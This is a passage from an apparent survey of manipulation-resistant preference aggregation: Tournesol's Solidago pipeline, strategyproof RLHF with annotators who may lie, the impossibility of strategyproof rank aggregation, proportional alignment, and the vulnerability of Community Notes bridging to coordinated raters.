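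The last step uses a modified median, which also supplies the resistant centre in the earlier steps. The ordinary median is the number z with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. The quadratically regularised median adds a penalty for moving away from zero. It is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is the report of voter n and the sum runs over everyone who rated the item.

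Suppose L is 1 and K voters all report 5. Below 5, each voter pulls the score z up with a force of 1, while the penalty pulls it down with a force of z. These forces balance at z = K, but the voters stop pulling the score up once it reaches 5, so the final score is the smaller of K and 5. One voter produces a score of 1, three produce 3, and five or more produce 5. A lone attacker who reported 5,000 would still produce a score of 1, because the force does not depend on how far the report is from the score.

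The same rule prevents sudden jumps. If 10 honest voters report −5 and 12 attackers report 5, the ordinary median is 5, but the regularised median is 2, the number of attackers minus the number of honest voters. With very many voters, the penalty matters little and the result approaches the ordinary median, so a large hostile majority can still win.

A voter gains nothing by exaggerating if they only want to bring this one score closer to their own rating. In the full algorithm, however, a false rating can also change how Mehestan adjusts for other people's scales, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the full algorithm is strategyproof.

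### The Solidago pipeline

*Robust Sparse Voting* takes the list of voters as given, but anyone running a public website has to decide whose votes to count. *Tournesol* (2021) describes an earlier version of the platform, which computed individual and collective scores together from the comparisons of verified contributors. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) presents the six-stage system that replaced it in September 2023.

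The first stage gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. An account gets full trust if its owner confirms an email address at a domain that makes it hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's but not that of the free service Proton Mail. Other people can gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. This stage splits a voucher's trust among the people they vouch for and an imaginary recipient that counts as five people. A fully trusted person who vouches for one friend passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. Vouching for a second friend reduces the first friend's share only to about 0.11. Without the imaginary recipient, the first friend's share would be halved.

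People who receive trust can pass some of it on, but it shrinks by at least a fifth at every step. Anyone can therefore create at most four times their own trust through chains of vouches (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4). Hoang and colleagues prove this limit for their algorithm, LipschiTrust, and report that earlier methods of spreading trust through a network did not guarantee such a limit for a single member.

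The second stage turns trust into voting rights for each video. Accounts with little or no trust still have some influence, but the extra votes they receive together on any video cannot exceed 2 plus 10% of the total trust in its raters. If ten fully trusted people have rated a video, the others share at most three extra votes. Contributors who rate a video privately get half their usual weight, because outsiders cannot check private ratings.

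In the third stage, the system uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model to estimate each contributor's own scores from their comparisons, which run from −10 to 10. It also records how uncertain each score is. Hoang and colleagues cite a proof that making someone's comparisons more favourable to a video never lowers that person's score for it.

The fourth stage puts all contributors' scores on a common scale with an adapted version of Mehestan. Most contributors are not active enough for the original, so the system first aligns up to 100 of the most active contributors who have a trust score of at least 0.1, and then scales everyone else's scores to match theirs. It also sets the zero point so that about 15% of rated videos fall below it. Contributors mostly choose good videos to rate, so without this shift an unrated video would be treated as equal to an average rated one.

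The fifth stage combines the scores for each video, with L set to 0.1. It uses a regularised 20% quantile instead of a regularised median, so a high score requires approval from contributors with about 80% of the voting weight. A video that half the contributors love and half hate gets a low score, which makes this a simple form of bridging. The sixth stage converts each raw score x into a displayed score between −100 and 100 with the formula 100x/√(1 + x²).

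Together, these settings limit the influence of large numbers of fake accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts with no trust all praise a video that nobody else has rated. They share two votes, so they can raise its raw score by at most 0.2. This gives a displayed score of at most 19.6, which is below the 20 a video needs for Tournesol to recommend it.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. They hid the ratings of the best items for half the voters and of the worst items for the other half. The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Normalising each voter's ratings separately and then taking the median also failed, even when voters rated many items. Mehestan succeeded once there were enough ratings, but did worse than separate normalisation when ratings were very sparse, because too few voters had rated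 the same items.

They then added malicious voters who all submitted the same random scores for every item, while honest voters rated only about 8% of the items. Compared with removing the limit, setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan much more accurate under this attack and only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest. Real attackers would choose their targets, though, so random scores are a fairly easy test.

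The synthetic tests of Solidago were smaller, with 30 users, and Hoang and colleagues repeated each one 100 times. In the first test, with 50 items, untrustworthy users wanted the opposite of what the honest users broadly agreed on. Stricter limits protected the results when many users were untrustworthy, while looser limits were more accurate when most were honest. In the second test, with 100 items, some users preferred to rate good videos, and very strict limits on the scaling stage made it harder to correct the resulting bias. According to the published settings, both tests used the regularised median, so they do not evaluate the 20% quantile that Tournesol uses.

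By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. A small server could handle this load, though each update took 40 minutes. There are no true scores to check the results against. Several active users welcomed the change, but Hoang and colleagues did not run a user survey. They varied the quantile on 484 videos that had at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors. Low quantiles pushed down videos on politics and on divisive subjects such as eating meat, as intended.

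The platform is still active, and research on its methods has continued. In May 2026, Tournesol updated the browser extension that shows its recommendations on YouTube. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) adds ordinary ratings to the comparisons. Its model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model learns from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget for collecting judgments, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Ratings identified the promising items using little of the budget, and comparisons could then separate them.

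Fageot and colleagues prove that SCoRa is also Lipschitz resilient, but their limit applies to each rating or comparison, not to each person. Someone who submits 100 judgments is therefore allowed 100 times as much influence as someone who submits one. This does little harm if the model only estimates one contributor's own scores, as in Solidago's third stage. A platform that pooled everyone's judgments in a single model would need a separate limit on each person.

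### The cost to small groups

The same limits apply to honest specialists. Suppose three fully trusted doctors each give an outstanding video about a rare disease a raw score of 2, which would display as 89. Their combined score cannot exceed 0.3, which displays as 29. It would take at least 20 such people to reach 89. Likewise, three doctors who spot dangerous advice in a video cannot push its score below −29.

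Videos in less common languages or on specialised subjects will often have too few raters to get a high score. Raising L would help them, but would help attackers just as much. Tournesol is also far from meeting the conditions of the sparse unanimity theorem. It averages about 11 comparisons per video, while in the example with four videos, each video needed 2,880 raters for the guarantee to hold at the same L.

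### Who gets a vote

Lipschitz resilience limits influence per unit of voting weight, so its protection depends on who gets that weight. One dishonest person with an accepted email address can create up to four units of trust through a large network of fake accounts. Their own vote adds one more, and the allowance for untrusted accounts adds 2.5, for a total of 7.5 votes. The limit on the raw score is then 0.75, which displays as 60, well above the threshold for recommendation. An attacker would struggle to reach this limit, partly because the low quantile makes praise count less than criticism, but the formal limits alone do not rule out a successful attack. Anyone who can issue email addresses at an accepted domain could do more damage, because every new account would start with full trust.

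Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole pipeline. The fourth stage of Solidago is a likely weak point because it relies on a set of 100 reference contributors. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods which align everyone to a chosen reference set usually fail Lipschitz resilience, because a small change in the set's membership can cause a jump in the results. Using the reference set made the system fast enough to run, but the proof for the original Mehestan does not cover this change.

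The trust system also favours some honest people over others. A university employee may get a full vote immediately, while someone with a free email address and one vouch from a fully trusted user has a trust score of at most 0.13. The allowance for untrusted accounts narrows this gap on videos with few raters, but not on popular ones. Hoang and colleagues suspect that the contributors are already far from representative. They suggest predicting how people who don't take part would have voted, which would give more weight to contributors from under-represented groups. But they warn that this would give attackers a reason to pretend to belong to those groups.

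## Training on preferences when annotators may lie

Tournesol limits how far each contributor can move a score, but contributors can still lie within that limit. The same problem arises when annotators know that their answers will steer an AI system. Some researchers try to remove the incentive to lie, which can greatly reduce average utility and is sometimes impossible. Others accept that people may lie and limit how much a group can gain based on its size.

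### How exaggeration moves an average

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites two cases of strategic reporting outside AI training. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain so that their forecasts count for more in a combined prediction. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim experience or equipment to get better-paid work. These cases make lying by annotators plausible, but they do not show how common it is.

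Suppose five annotators disagree about how many safety warnings a chatbot should give. Each has a weight, positive if they want more warnings and negative if they want fewer. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −1. The average is 0.08, so a system that maximises average utility gives as many warnings as it can. If the fifth annotator reports −2, the average falls to −0.12 and the system removes every warning. The median is 0.3 in both cases.

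Annotators can exaggerate even though they only choose between pairs of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1, an annotator who values one response 1 point more than another chooses it 73% of the time. If the gap is 2 points, they choose it 88% of the time. An annotator can therefore double their apparent weight by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

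### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with k annotators, who each compare n fixed pairs of responses. Every response has known features, and each annotator values it by a weighted sum of those features, using their own weights. Annotators want the trained system to do well by their own weights, and may answer as if they had different ones. The designer wants to maximize the annotators' average utility.

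They show that two existing methods reward lying, one that maximises average utility and one that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator. Under the first, a single liar can do almost unlimited damage. The table adds numbers and invented features to their example. Ten annotators care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about seeing a certain product mentioned, with a weight of 1.

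| | Accuracy | Product mention | Bullet points | Total utility, honest reports | Total utility after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

The system chooses a if everyone is honest, but switches to b if the eleventh annotator pretends to care only about bullet points, which nobody values. The true total then falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and a smaller product mention would make the loss larger.

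The example works only if one person can report a weight as large as the other ten people's weights combined. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would block this particular lie, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. This limit holds no matter how much data the method uses.

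Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, which each values at nearly 1, so choosing it would give a total utility of nearly 100. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries apply. A strategyproof method must therefore follow a single annotator, choose between two fixed responses, or mix such rules at random. Following any one annotator gives a total barely above 1. Fixing two responses in advance does no better if there are many possible compromises, because the pair will probably not include the shared second choice.

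This is a worst case, and annotators who broadly agree would lose much less. But it means that a method with a better guarantee must either restrict people's preferences and the available policies, or let annotators sometimes gain a little by lying.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that best explain each annotator's choices. It has three steps:

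1. For each annotator, it estimates the weights and builds a confidence set around them. This is a range of weights that very probably includes the ones the annotator answered by.
2. It takes one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and finds the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
3. It scores each policy by the plausible median under which that policy does worst, then chooses the policy with the best score.

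Suppose a policy can set one feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three annotators' estimated weights on it are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. If each estimate could be off by 0.2, the median could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Either raising or lowering the feature could do harm, so the cautious choice is 0. With more comparisons, the possible error might shrink to 0.05. The median would then lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so the algorithm would set the feature to 1.

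If the algorithm had direct access to the weights and the policy could set each feature independently, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. The best policy would then raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one. If you want more of a feature and its median is positive when you report honestly, the policy already raises it as far as it can. If the median is negative, reporting a larger positive weight will not change it.

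The algorithm sees only choices, however, and estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign. A lie may therefore still help a little. With high probability, the gain is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and κ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies. Coverage of the best policy is not enough, because a liar might steer the system towards any policy. Annotators cannot change κ by lying, since it depends only on which pairs they receive. Halving the limit takes roughly four times as many comparisons per annotator.

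#### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each annotator's comparisons must also cover all possible policies well. The hardest assumption to meet is that a policy can set each feature independently. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as short and as detailed as possible. In the table, the eleventh annotator lied about bullet points because the response that mentioned the product also had many bullet points. If the system could have chosen bullet points and product mentions separately, this lie would have achieved nothing.

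There is also a limit on how much average utility the algorithm loses. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, it is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons to kethe term the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. A better method or proof might avoid this, because Kleine Buening and colleagues' lower bound does not grow with k.

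The first term comes from using a median to approximate an average. It shrinks as more people take part only if the median approaches the average, as it does when weights are spread symmetrically. The theorem does not list this condition as an assumption, but the condition fails in the earlier airport example, where a narrow majority mildly favours the plan and a large minority strongly opposes it. With that split, the average is negative and the median is positive however many people take part.

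### Votes, checks and payments

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, but they study how to combine the weights people report rather than how to estimate them. In one of their methods, people vote separately on each choice the system will face between two actions. This is strategyproof because each vote has only two outcomes and a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each choice. But a vote shows only which action someone prefers, not how strongly, so 51 people with mild preferences can again outvote 49 with strong ones.

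Following the preferences of a randomly chosen person is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match this lottery's average effect on everyone's welfare, or come arbitrarily close to it, so the designer does not have to choose someone at random.

Hao and Duan use a different approach for questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a road was congested. Their platform gives more weight to workers whose reports turn out to be accurate, and they prove that honesty is then each worker's best strategy. Compared with always following the most accurate worker, the platform's extra loss over T rounds grows only as √T. If the platform uses the median report instead, the extra loss can grow in proportion to T, because the median ignores how accurate each worker has been. Their method cannot settle disagreements about values, because there is no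 later measurement to check them against.

Payments can work without such a check. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a classic scheme from auction theory to preference feedback about how to allocate resources. The scheme charges people for the loss their reports impose on others, which removes the gain from exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical for annotation.

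### The impossibility of strategyproof rank aggregation

Search engines, hiring committees and leaderboards often need a full ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that strategyproofness is usually no easier to achieve in this setting, even though a ranking can give each voter part of what they want.

The theorem assumes that voters prefer a result that agrees with their own ranking on more pairs of options. It requires a rule to treat all voters equally and to put X above Y whenever every voter does. No strategyproof rule meets both requirements if there are

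- at least five options and an even number of voters, or
- four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

Under Kemeny's rule, a voter can sometimes get a result closer to their true ranking by lying. The rule returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters, where a disagreement is a pair of options that a voter ranks in the opposite order. Suppose five voters rank four options abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The rule returns dabc, which has 13 disagreements, while cdab has 14. If the fourth voter reports cbda instead of bcda, these totals swap and cdab wins. The fourth voter's true ranking disagrees with cdab on three pairs and with dabc on four.

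A separate majority vote on each pair would be strategyproof, because a false vote could only make the result on that pair worse for the voter. But the separate results may form a Condorcet cycle. A rule that must return a consistent ranking then has to overrule some majorities, and a false report on one pair can change the result on others.

Lederer proved two small cases by computer. For five options and two voters, Lederer used a program to write the requirements as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses. Each variable is true if the rule returns a certain ranking for a certain profile. Another program showed that no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Lederer proved the second case, with four options and four voters, in the same way.

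Two short arguments extend these cases. If a suitable rule existed for six options, we could turn it into a rule for five by adding a dummy option at the bottom of every ballot. Similarly, we could turn a rule for four voters into one for two by counting each ballot twice. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the whole argument. A written proof of the first case takes more than 20 pages.

The theorem does not cover odd numbers of voters, and the computer search found suitable rules for four options with three or five voters. But with at least five options, the impossibility extends to every odd number of voters from three upwards if the rule must also respect any preference that all but one voter share. It is unknown whether good strategyproof rules exist for voters who compare rankings differently, for instance by caring more about the top places. The theorem also does not cover rules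 that use chance, such as adopting a randomly drawn ballot, which treats everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to lie.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying, by counting the pairs of options on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking. With ten options, a voter can sometimes multiply this number by at least 35 under Kemeny's rule. Under the Borda count, the factor has no limit, because a voter who agrees with the result on no pairs can still gain by lying. A rule that orders options by the worst place any voter gives them limits the factor to 8, but any voter can then push an option into the lowest group by ranking it last.

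### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each group influence in proportion to its size. They group people by their favourite response. If w(x) is the share of people whose favourite is x, and π(x) is the probability that the trained system gives x, they want two conditions to hold:

- Population-proportional alignment: π(x) is at least α × w(x) for every response x. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and may depend on the profile. An α of 1 means exact proportionality.
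- Population-bounded manipulability: if the people who favour x all lie while everyone else's answers stay fixed, π(x) is at most γ₁ × w(x) + γ₂. Here γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1, so a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

Suppose 51% of people prefer response 1 and 49% prefer response 2. Without their penalties for moving away from the original model, RLHF and Nash learning always give response 1. If 2% of people then switch to response 2, both methods always give response 2. A proportional system would only lower the probability of response 1 from 51% to 49%.

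#### Bounding group sizes from pairwise data

Drawing a ballot at random and following it would meet both conditions perfectly, but pairwise data don't show how many people rank each option first. Suppose one-third of people rank the options A, B, C, one-third rank them B, A, C, and one-third rank them C, A, B. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. The pairwise results would be the same if two-thirds ranked them A, B, C and one-third ranked them C, B, A, but then nobody would rank B first.

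The data do, however, set an upper limit on the size of each group. People whose favourite is x choose it over every rival, so their share of the population cannot exceed x's lowest share of support in any pairwise comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit u(x) and give each response a probability proportional to it. In the two-group example, the limits are 51% and 49%, so each response's probability exactly equals the share of people who favour it.

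They prove that every response then gets at least 1/Σu of its group's share, where Σu is the sum of all the limits. A designer can calculate this guarantee from the data, but it can be weak when there are many responses. If there are 20 responses and annotators split evenly on every pair, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its share.

They also prove that a lying group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most

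u / (u + 1 − w),

which is never more than (1 + w)/2. The table applies the method to a profile that they use to show how a group can manipulate the Borda count. Of 100 people, 30 rank A, B, C, 45 rank B, A, C, and 25 rank C, A, B. The 45 then lie by reporting B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True first places | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Borda score, honest | 130 | 120 | 50 |
| Borda score after the lie | 85 | 120 | 95 |
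| Upper limit u, honest | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Probability, honest | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Upper limit u after the lie | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Probability after the lie | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Under the Borda count, the lie takes B from certain defeat to certain victory. Under the proportional method, it raises B's probability from 36% to 45%, which is the group's true share. The group still gains from lying, but without pushing other groups below their fair shares. With honest rankings, A received more than its share because so many people ranked it second.

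#### Experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They compared each method's policy with one that picks films at random. RLHF's policy won 78% of these comparisons and Nash learning's won 77%, but both left at least one group with none of its share. The proportional method's policy won only 60%, but gave every group at least 49% of its share.

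Designers can choose a point between these extremes by shifting probability towards the responses with the highest limits. With a moderate shift, a lying group raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. In the extreme case, the method always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it no longer guarantees minorities anything.

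They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared the results with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On simulated preferences about colours, the proportional method beat the original model 62% of the time, against 86% for direct optimization. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share with the proportional method and almost nothing with direct optimization. In a test with friendly and unfriendly answers, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, against 38% with direct optimization, and the win rates were almost equal. When the groups differed in expertise, it got 14% with the proportional method and 13% with direct optimization. Another language model simulated the annotators in the last two tests and classified the answers, so this is weak evidence that the method would represent real groups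 well.

### Removing the gain or capping it

Under a strategyproof method, people can answer honestly without having to guess what others will say. The proportional method is not strategyproof, as the 45 people in the table would have done better by lying if they cared only about their favourite. The same lie raised C, their last choice, from 20% to 25%, so people who strongly disliked C might prefer to stay honest.

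The proportional method protects better than the median against a large coordinated group. A group with 51% of the annotators can decide the direction of every feature under the median, and a smaller group can decide any feature on which the others are closely divided. Under the proportional method, a 51% group cannot push its favourite above 75.5%, though fake accounts still gain influence as their number grows.

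Guaranteeing each group a proportional share of the answers can do harm even if nobody lies. If 5% of annotators most want a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, a fully proportional system gives that advice about 5% of the time. The median would usually leave out that advice, but it would leave out a harmless minority's preferred answer just as easily. Proportionality therefore suits questions with several acceptable answers, and a designer who uses it has to exclude unacceptable answers beforehand.

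The two methods also need different data. The median requires many comparisons from each annotator and a record of who made each one. The proportional method can use pooled comparisons, even if each annotator supplies only one, but it needs enough of them to estimate the vote between every pair of responses.

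## Community Notes and agreement across opposing groups

A chatbot can give each group its share of the answers, but a platform must either show a correction under a post or leave it out. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), decides by bridging, which rewards support from people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters from opposing camps find it helpful. This stops a large group from publishing notes that only its own members support, but it also leaves about nine in ten notes unpublished. The system infers each rater's camp from past ratings, which raters can choose strategically to influence the result.

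Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems. Meta's version covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta, *Community Notes*). According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta, too, defines consensus as helpful ratings from contributors who previously disagreed. Most research concerns X because it publishes both its code and its ratings.

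### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the global mean, i(u) is the rater's leniency and i(n) is the note's quality. f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. The product f(u)f(n) is positive if both positions are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

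Nobody tells the algorithm what a rater believes. It estimates all these numbers together by minimising

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ₁ × (μ² + Σ i²) + λ₂ × Σ f²,

where λ₁ is 0.15 and λ₂ is 0.03, before a scaling factor. People who judge the same notes in the same way end up close together on the line, which in practice mostly runs from the political left to the right. The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small unless the ratings justify larger ones. Because the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the fit attributes support to a shared viewpoint when it can.

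To appear, a note must have a quality score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several further checks. Because of the penalty, the score also depends on the number of ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty works like about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness beyond the raters' usual leniency. If typical raters from both sides all find a note helpful, its score is 0.35 after ten ratings and passes 0.40 only at the fourteenth.

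### What happens to one-sided support

Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1. Let μ and each rater's leniency be 0.17, which is typical on X for both. The table shows the scores of four notes, calculated with Laprevotte's scaling of the penalties and with the raters' viewpoints and leniency held fixed.

| Ratings | Share who find the note helpful | Quality | Viewpoint |
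|---|---|---|---|
| 90 left-wing raters, all helpful | 100% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 900 left-wing raters, all helpful | 100% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 90 left-wing raters, all helpful; 10 right-wing raters, all not helpful | 90% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 50 raters from each side, 40 of each helpful | 80% | 0.42 | 0 |

Only the last note passes the threshold, although it has the lowest approval. For the third note, a fit without penalties would need 0.34 + i + f = 1 for the left and 0.34 + i − f = 0 for the right, which gives a quality (i) of 0.16 and a viewpoint (f) of 0.50. The viewpoint term therefore accounts for most of the left's support above the 0.34 baseline.

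When only left-wing raters have rated a note, the data cannot separate quality from viewpoint, so the split depends on the penalties. With these penalties, five times as much of the support goes to viewpoint as to quality, however many left-wing raters there are.

The third note scores slightly higher than the first, even though the only difference is ten added ratings of "not helpful". With ratings only from the left, the model predicts a right-wing rating of −0.09, which is lower than anyone can give. The actual ratings of 0 are higher than predicted, so the quality score rises. Selvam and colleagues show that unfavourable ratings can also raise a note's score in the real system.

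### Few notes appear, and many arrive late

Only 8.3% of the notes proposed on X up to January 2025 reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Meta has reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes.

Some of the missing notes have good ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed all the core algorithm's other checks. About a third would pass the quality threshold if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings. Among older notes in this group, 44% received none from qualified raters after their first day.

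Notes can substantially reduce the spread of misleading posts if they appear early. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) cites a reduction in reposts of about 50% for notes that appear within 12 hours, and less than 10% for those that appear after about 48 hours.

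These figures describe posts that receive a note, and most false posts may never get one. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (eNCA, October 2026) reported a study in which X's system missed the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections. Before the same elections, Meta had replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own Community Notes. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the amateurs writing Meta's notes behaved differently from professionals.

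Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes to increase the supply. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has risen by 86%. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached that status. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but the AI writer uses models trained on past ratings to choose posts and discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Raters' preferences therefore also affect which notes it proposes.

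#### Notes that disappear

A note that X displays can later disappear as new ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were those on posts by accounts with many followers.

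Publishing a note changed how people rated it. The number of ratings rose by 39%. Raters who had often agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who had often disagreed became less favourable. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the later ratings from raters who had often disagreed with the author, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does.

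The rerun is weak evidence for that conclusion. Removing a note's likely critics will usually raise its score, and a bridging rule relies on disagreement from the other camp. Some notes would also disappear without polarisation, because a lucky run of early ratings can push a note over the threshold.

### How a minority can suppress notes

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ones. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with activity distributed as on X. The researchers set each note's true quality and viewpoint in advance, then checked which notes the algorithm published.

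When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left out only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the ratings were still honest but realistically sparse, it left out roughly 40% or more in most settings. These errors had a small effect in a setting without polarisation, where the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

The researchers then added bad raters, who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. When bad raters targeted only notes with one political leaning, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every targeted note, and other notes were largely unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

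The algorithm tries to exclude unreliable raters by removing people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This works while unreliable raters are rare. Once there are enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings match those decisions and the filter no longer removes them.

On a system with 1.3 million raters, 5% would be 65,000 accounts, which few attackers could organise. The simulated bad raters also knew exactly which notes were helpful. However, activity on X is so uneven that far fewer than 65,000 busy accounts could supply 5% of the ratings.

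Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters cast about 80% of the 184 million ratings up to December 2025. In a sample of notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, the most active raters were also the most politically polarised. They then reran X's code without the most active raters. Removing ten of them would have taken down 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%. Removing 10,000, less than 1% of all raters, would have changed many more decisions.

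This shows that the results depend on a few people, but not that those people bias the results. Removing the busiest raters also removes many honest ratings, and a note may fall below the threshold only because it has fewer ratings. Tournesol limits how far one contributor can move each score, but this would not solve the problem by itself because that person could still move any number of scores.

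### Synthetic consensus

Bridging makes ordinary vote-stuffing much less effective, because 900 similar accounts have no more effect than 90. But the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past behaviour, which the rater controls. One person can run several accounts and give them histories that make them look like people who disagree. If those accounts later support the same note, the algorithm may mistake their coordination for agreement between opposing camps. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. The same weakness could affect any rule that gives extra weight to agreement between unlike people, including crowdfunding rules that discount similar donors.

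Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, studied this risk using X's historical data. For notes with at least ten ratings and below-median quality scores, they estimated how many additional coordinated ratings each note would need to pass the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of these notes. They ran all the tests offline, not on the live platform.

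The 10.7% figure applies to the core formula alone, and X's full system has other defences:

- It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings for notes that then score too low.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line.

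The third check does little against accounts that already appear to be on both sides. The first check is more useful because accounts that repeatedly work together leave a pattern. Publishing a note also attracts ratings from real contributors, who may get a bad note taken down.

X added another defence because of this research. The system asks some contributors to rate particular notes, which an attacker cannot easily choose. X does not publish a note if its score among these solicited ratings differs too much from its overall score. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if only 1% of accounts could vote on a given note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. The benefit in practice depends on how many solicited ratings each note receives.

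Other defences also have drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest people, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. Publishing the code and ratings helps attackers understand the system, but it also made this study and the resulting defence possible.

### Raters who learn to conform

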